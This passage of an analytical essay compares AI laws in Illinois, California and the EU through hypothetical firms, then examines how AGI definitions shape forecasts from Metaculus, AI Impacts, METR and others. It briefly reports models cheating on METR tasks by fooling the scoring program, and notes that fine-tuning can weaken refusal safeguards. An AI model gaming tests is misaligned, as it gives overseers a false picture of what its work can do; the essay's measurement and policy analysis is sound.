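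Brook's position in Illinois is less clear. That state's law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so Brook's version might qualify as a frontier model if it is still general enough. Brook would then have to publish a basic description of the model, but would not need an audit because its revenue is too low.

California's law covers the manager's dismissals but not the screening of applicants, which the version that Newsom vetoed would have covered. Someone at Cask would have had to confirm each low score from personnel records or other evidence, and Cask would have had to tell each worker in writing that it had relied on the tool. If the manager told nobody about using the tool, the workers might never find out, because the employer has to send the notice. Ordinary discrimination law would also apply to both the screening and the dismissals if, for example,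 the scores unlawfully disadvantaged women, and a court could apply it without defining AI.

The result is very different if a Cask employee uses the tool to help him break into a competitor's network. Hacking is a crime, but a list of regulated uses would not help anyone spot him beforehand. The main protection would be the safeguards that Alder added because of its capability threshold, and Brook may have unintentionally weakened them, since extra training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Even if the attack caused $2 billion of damage, it would not meet Illinois's definition of a catastrophic risk, because that definition covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight.

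### How the EU's Act combines the approaches

The EU's AI Act contains most of these kinds of rule. It uses a broad definition of AI to set its scope, then regulates Brook and Cask according to their use. It regulates Alder separately, because it presumes that a model trained with as much computation as Alder's has "high-impact capabilities".

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This keeps the definition up to date, but a model that can help somebody make a weapon may no longer count as one of the most advanced once a rival releases a better one, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. That would avoid this problem but would require tests that are still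 unreliable in biology.

Relatively few of the Act's rules depend on the developer's size or overall conduct. Small firms get some relief, such as lower maximum fines, but Alder's main duties depend on what its model is and, largely, on whether Alder puts it on the market. If Alder kept a powerful model purely for internal use, much of the Act might not apply, whereas Illinois explicitly requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use.

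Parts of the Act also take effect at different times. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. If Alder had released its model in October 2026, it would already have had duties under the Act. Brook could have sold its hiring tool for another fourteen months before the high-risk rules applied.

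## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

When EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, they in effect had to guess what AI will be able to do by the time the rules apply. Published forecasts are little help, because median dates for something like human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions. To see how much the definition matters, we first compare one group's forecasts under several definitions, then compare forecasts across groups.

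### One group, several definitions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish a forecast. It combines the forecasts into a median, the date by which the crowd gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. In late October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. Nearly 2,000 people had answered each question.

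An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests that one unified system has to pass, all of them easy for a typical college graduate:

- Hold a conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, from a chatbot contest that has since closed.
- Score 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, such as whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".
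- Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, from less than 100 hours of play.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a question from another forecasting site and describes the tests for the stronger milestone. Judges question the system for two hours, using text, pictures and sound, and try to expose it as a machine. The system must also do well in an exam covering dozens of subjects, solve programming problems from job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions.

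Moving from the weaker definition to the stronger one therefore delays the median by just over three years. The median for the stronger definition changed less than that during nearly two years of fast progress in AI. In December 2024, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was January 2032, only fourteen months later than in October 2026. All of that change came after July 2026, when the medians were still August 2028 for the weaker definition and October 2032 for the stronger one.

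Metaculus originally called the weaker milestone "artificial general intelligence". AI models can now solve far harder mathematics problems than those on the SAT, but the question is still open, probably because of its detailed conditions. A developer that trains on much of the internet would struggle to show that its training data included fewer than ten SAT papers, and no company gains much from testing its model on a game from 1984. The 2027 date is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will run the tests.

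Taken together, the Metaculus medians also put superintelligence before general AI. On a third question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that gap to the median date for weakly general AI gives about January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI. This comparison is rough, because medians from different questions don't simply add up and only about a fifth as many people answered the third question.

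The definition seems to matter much more in surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked when machines will be able to do work better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about every task, and by 2116 when it was about every occupation. Both questions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption.

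The definitions can't explain the 69-year difference. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is later, but they mention differences in the survey. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured a machine replacing a priest or a midwife may well give a later date than somebody who has thought only about tasks in general.

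AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the survey's forecasts as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both dates are earlier than in the previous survey, but they are still 56 years apart.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half for its chance by a given year. For the question about tasks, asking for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while asking for a chance put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gets a combined median of 2073. He advises against quoting that median alone and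 prefers to say that researchers see a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that answers about the chance of automating all occupations by 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%, so a single median year falls between the two groups and describes neither.

Readers can misread even a careful forecast when a single year stands for a range. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named *AI 2027* after the year they thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

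Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, separates capability from utility in his forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, will last less than ten years. He therefore expects, roughly, that AI will be able to do most office work in the mid-2030s and will be doing half of it in the mid-2040s. The first date alone would mislead a reader who wants to know when to worry about an office job. This is the clearest of these comparisons because both dates, about ten years apart, come from one person with one view of the future.

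### Different groups

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, expected an "automated coder" by mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His date is more than twenty years earlier than the median expert's, but an automated coder and AGI are very different milestones.

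The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. If AI fell short in just one occupation, that could delay AGI for years. An automated coder, by contrast, only has to be good enough at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

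The 2050 date also has a condition. The median expert saw an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. If one person held both views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The same experts gave a 75% chance that AGI would arrive by 2065 if it arrives at all, which makes the overall chance 60%. The overall chance would then reach 50% in about 2057. Respondents were also predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so an expert who thinks colleagues are slow to admit things should give a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this type of question before, and it revised an earlier report after a critic objected to how it had presented one.

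The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government restrictions or voluntary pauses. This is a substantial assumption given OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

The institute asked all three groups when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Because the groups answered the same question, these figures show how far they disagree about the future. The largest gap is nine years, much smaller than the 22 years between 2028 and 2050.

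### METR's time horizon

The eight-hour question comes from METR's time horizon, which tracks AI progress without giving a date for AGI. The horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

METR gathers tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long skilled people take on each. It then has a model attempt every task several times and records how often it succeeds. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

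chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, since 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.8, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 5 minutes.

A forecaster who uses the horizon must therefore choose a level of reliability. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. If horizons at every level of reliability double at that rate, a model that can do an 8-hour task half the time will come eight months before one that can do it 80% of the time, and more than two years before one that can do it 99% of the time. A 50% success rate may be enough for drafts that an employee can easily check, but it is too low for software that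 sends out payments.

The choice of tasks affects forecasts just as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks.

The measured horizon also depends on what counts as success. A model can sometimes pass a test by cheating, for example by fooling the program that scores it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from 11 to 270 hours takes about a year and a half.

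METR did not regard any of these figures as robust, and it considers all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figures probably vary so widely because Sol succeeds at most of the tasks, which means that reclassifying a few attempts can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Which count is best depends on what the reader wants to know. For a customer, cheating is failure, because a program that only appears to work is useless. For someone estimating what the model could do without cheating, 11 hours may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. A developer planning a secure test environment should probably pay most attention to the cheating itself.

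The same choice affects claims about AGI. METR uses "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that last for months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But under the most generous count, Sol could already handle projects of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in 2026, while under the strictest count it could manage about a day and a half.

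### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover mainly software. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and treats the expected score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software then finds the values that best fit all the published scores. With a = 0.2 and D = 145, a model at 150 should score 73% and one at 160 should score 95%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

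GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. The index is useful for detecting whether progress is speeding up, because new, harder benchmarks can extend it once models get full marks on an existing one. But the size of a point is arbitrary, and no score corresponds to "AGI". If scores keep rising by about 15 points a year, the best model should reach 182 in late 2027, and nobody knows what such a model will be able to do in an office or a laboratory. A single number also hides uneven abilities, such as the profile that Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness".

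### Forecasting from use

The AI Futures Project has moved some of its weight from tests to measures of use. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project explains that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. It now mainly extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift that an automated coder would give, and d the number of months in which (uplift − 1) doubles, the wait is

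months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028.

With this method, the forecast depends much more on today's uplift than on the exact definition of the milestone. The project's full model uses a U of 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by less than four months because growth is so fast by then. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of developers, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, while starting from 4 gives September 2027.

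The project's other measures give similar dates. It estimates that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, and it extends this trend to the revenue it guesses a company with an automated coder would earn. Kokotajlo finds the agreement between revenue, uplift and time horizons somewhat reassuring. But the project admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The update moved the project's dates slightly earlier, and the AI Futures Project had not published a newer update by late November.

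AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools by November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every day of human work. It also describes a scale from 0 (AI does nothing) to 5 (AI works with full autonomy), on which Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its research work was at level 3, "AI collaborates", or above. But Reuters reported in September that Claude "leads" only about a quarter of that work. Whether AI already does most of Anthropic's research therefore depends on whether "does" means collaborating or leading.

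### Which target suits which decision

A forecast is useful if it bears on a decision, if people can see in time whether it is coming true, and if nobody can easily make the number look better than the reality. The targets differ greatly in how well they meet these criteria.

| Target | Decision it could inform | Visible in time? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Long-term plans for education and pensions | No, most of the panel must first agree | Experts may disagree long after the change |
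| Metaculus's weaker milestone | Hardly any | Yes, if someone runs the tests | A developer's credible claim may be enough |
| METR's time horizon | How long to let an AI agent work unsupervised | Yes, until models outgrow the tasks | Cheating, or training on similar tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Whether to bring forward a review of safety rules | Usually soon after a model's release | Training for the benchmarks it includes |
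| Coding uplift | Preparing for much faster AI research | Partly, since companies hold the data | Staff may overrate their tools |
| AI companies' revenue | Investment in power stations and data centres | Yes | Discounts, or customers who pay but gain little |
| Share of firms using AI | When to expand retraining | Yes, a few months late | Trivial use counts as much as heavy use |

The earlier evidence on adoption suggests that the last two targets are the best guides to jobs and growth but could be reached too late to guide decisions about misuse. No target suits every decision, which is a reason to choose the decision before the target.

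### One simple question or several specific ones

People who want specific milestones, such as the four that Helen Toner listed, can point out that readers may learn nothing from a date for AGI about the danger that worries them. A commenter on AI Impacts' account of its 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before machines could do every task or every job. The commenter would prefer a forecast of when AI could gain a decisive advantage over people.

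Another advantage of specific forecasts is that they can prove wrong quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which suggests the experts may be underestimating the pace of progress. Nobody can check the 2050 forecast this soon. Epoch AI has also helped to analyse a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress a year ahead, so that their answers could be scored when the year ended.

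But specific questions become less informative over time. Montezuma's Revenge was a reasonable choice because the game was notoriously hard for AI, but it is now almost useless as a measure. To track public concern about AI, the AI Futures Project predicted the result of one opinion poll. The result hardly changed, although the project's members believe that people think about AI much more than they did a year ago. They now wonder whether they picked the wrong measure.

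A simple question can be asked in the same words for decades. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task, and the forecast date has moved from 2061 to 2042. The wording is flawed and the exact year deserves little trust, but the flaw was there each time, so the shift still probably reflects a change in researchers' views. However, the people surveyed have also changed, and the latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies. A broad question also covers routes to advanced AI that nobody thought to list, and a minister or a journalist can understand the answer.

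People may no longer agree on whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. A median taken from such answers would mix views about the future with views about the present, and it might change simply because more people had decided to call current systems AGI.

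The old question is worth keeping, with its wording unchanged, for tracking the long trend, because even a better definition would break the series. Specific questions seem clearly better for decisions, as long as someone replaces them when they stop being informative. Forecasters can also connect the two kinds of question by asking what would follow from something we could observe. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical scenarios came true. Eighteen people are too few to settle anything, but a government could use such forecasts without first deciding whether any of the scenarios was AGI.
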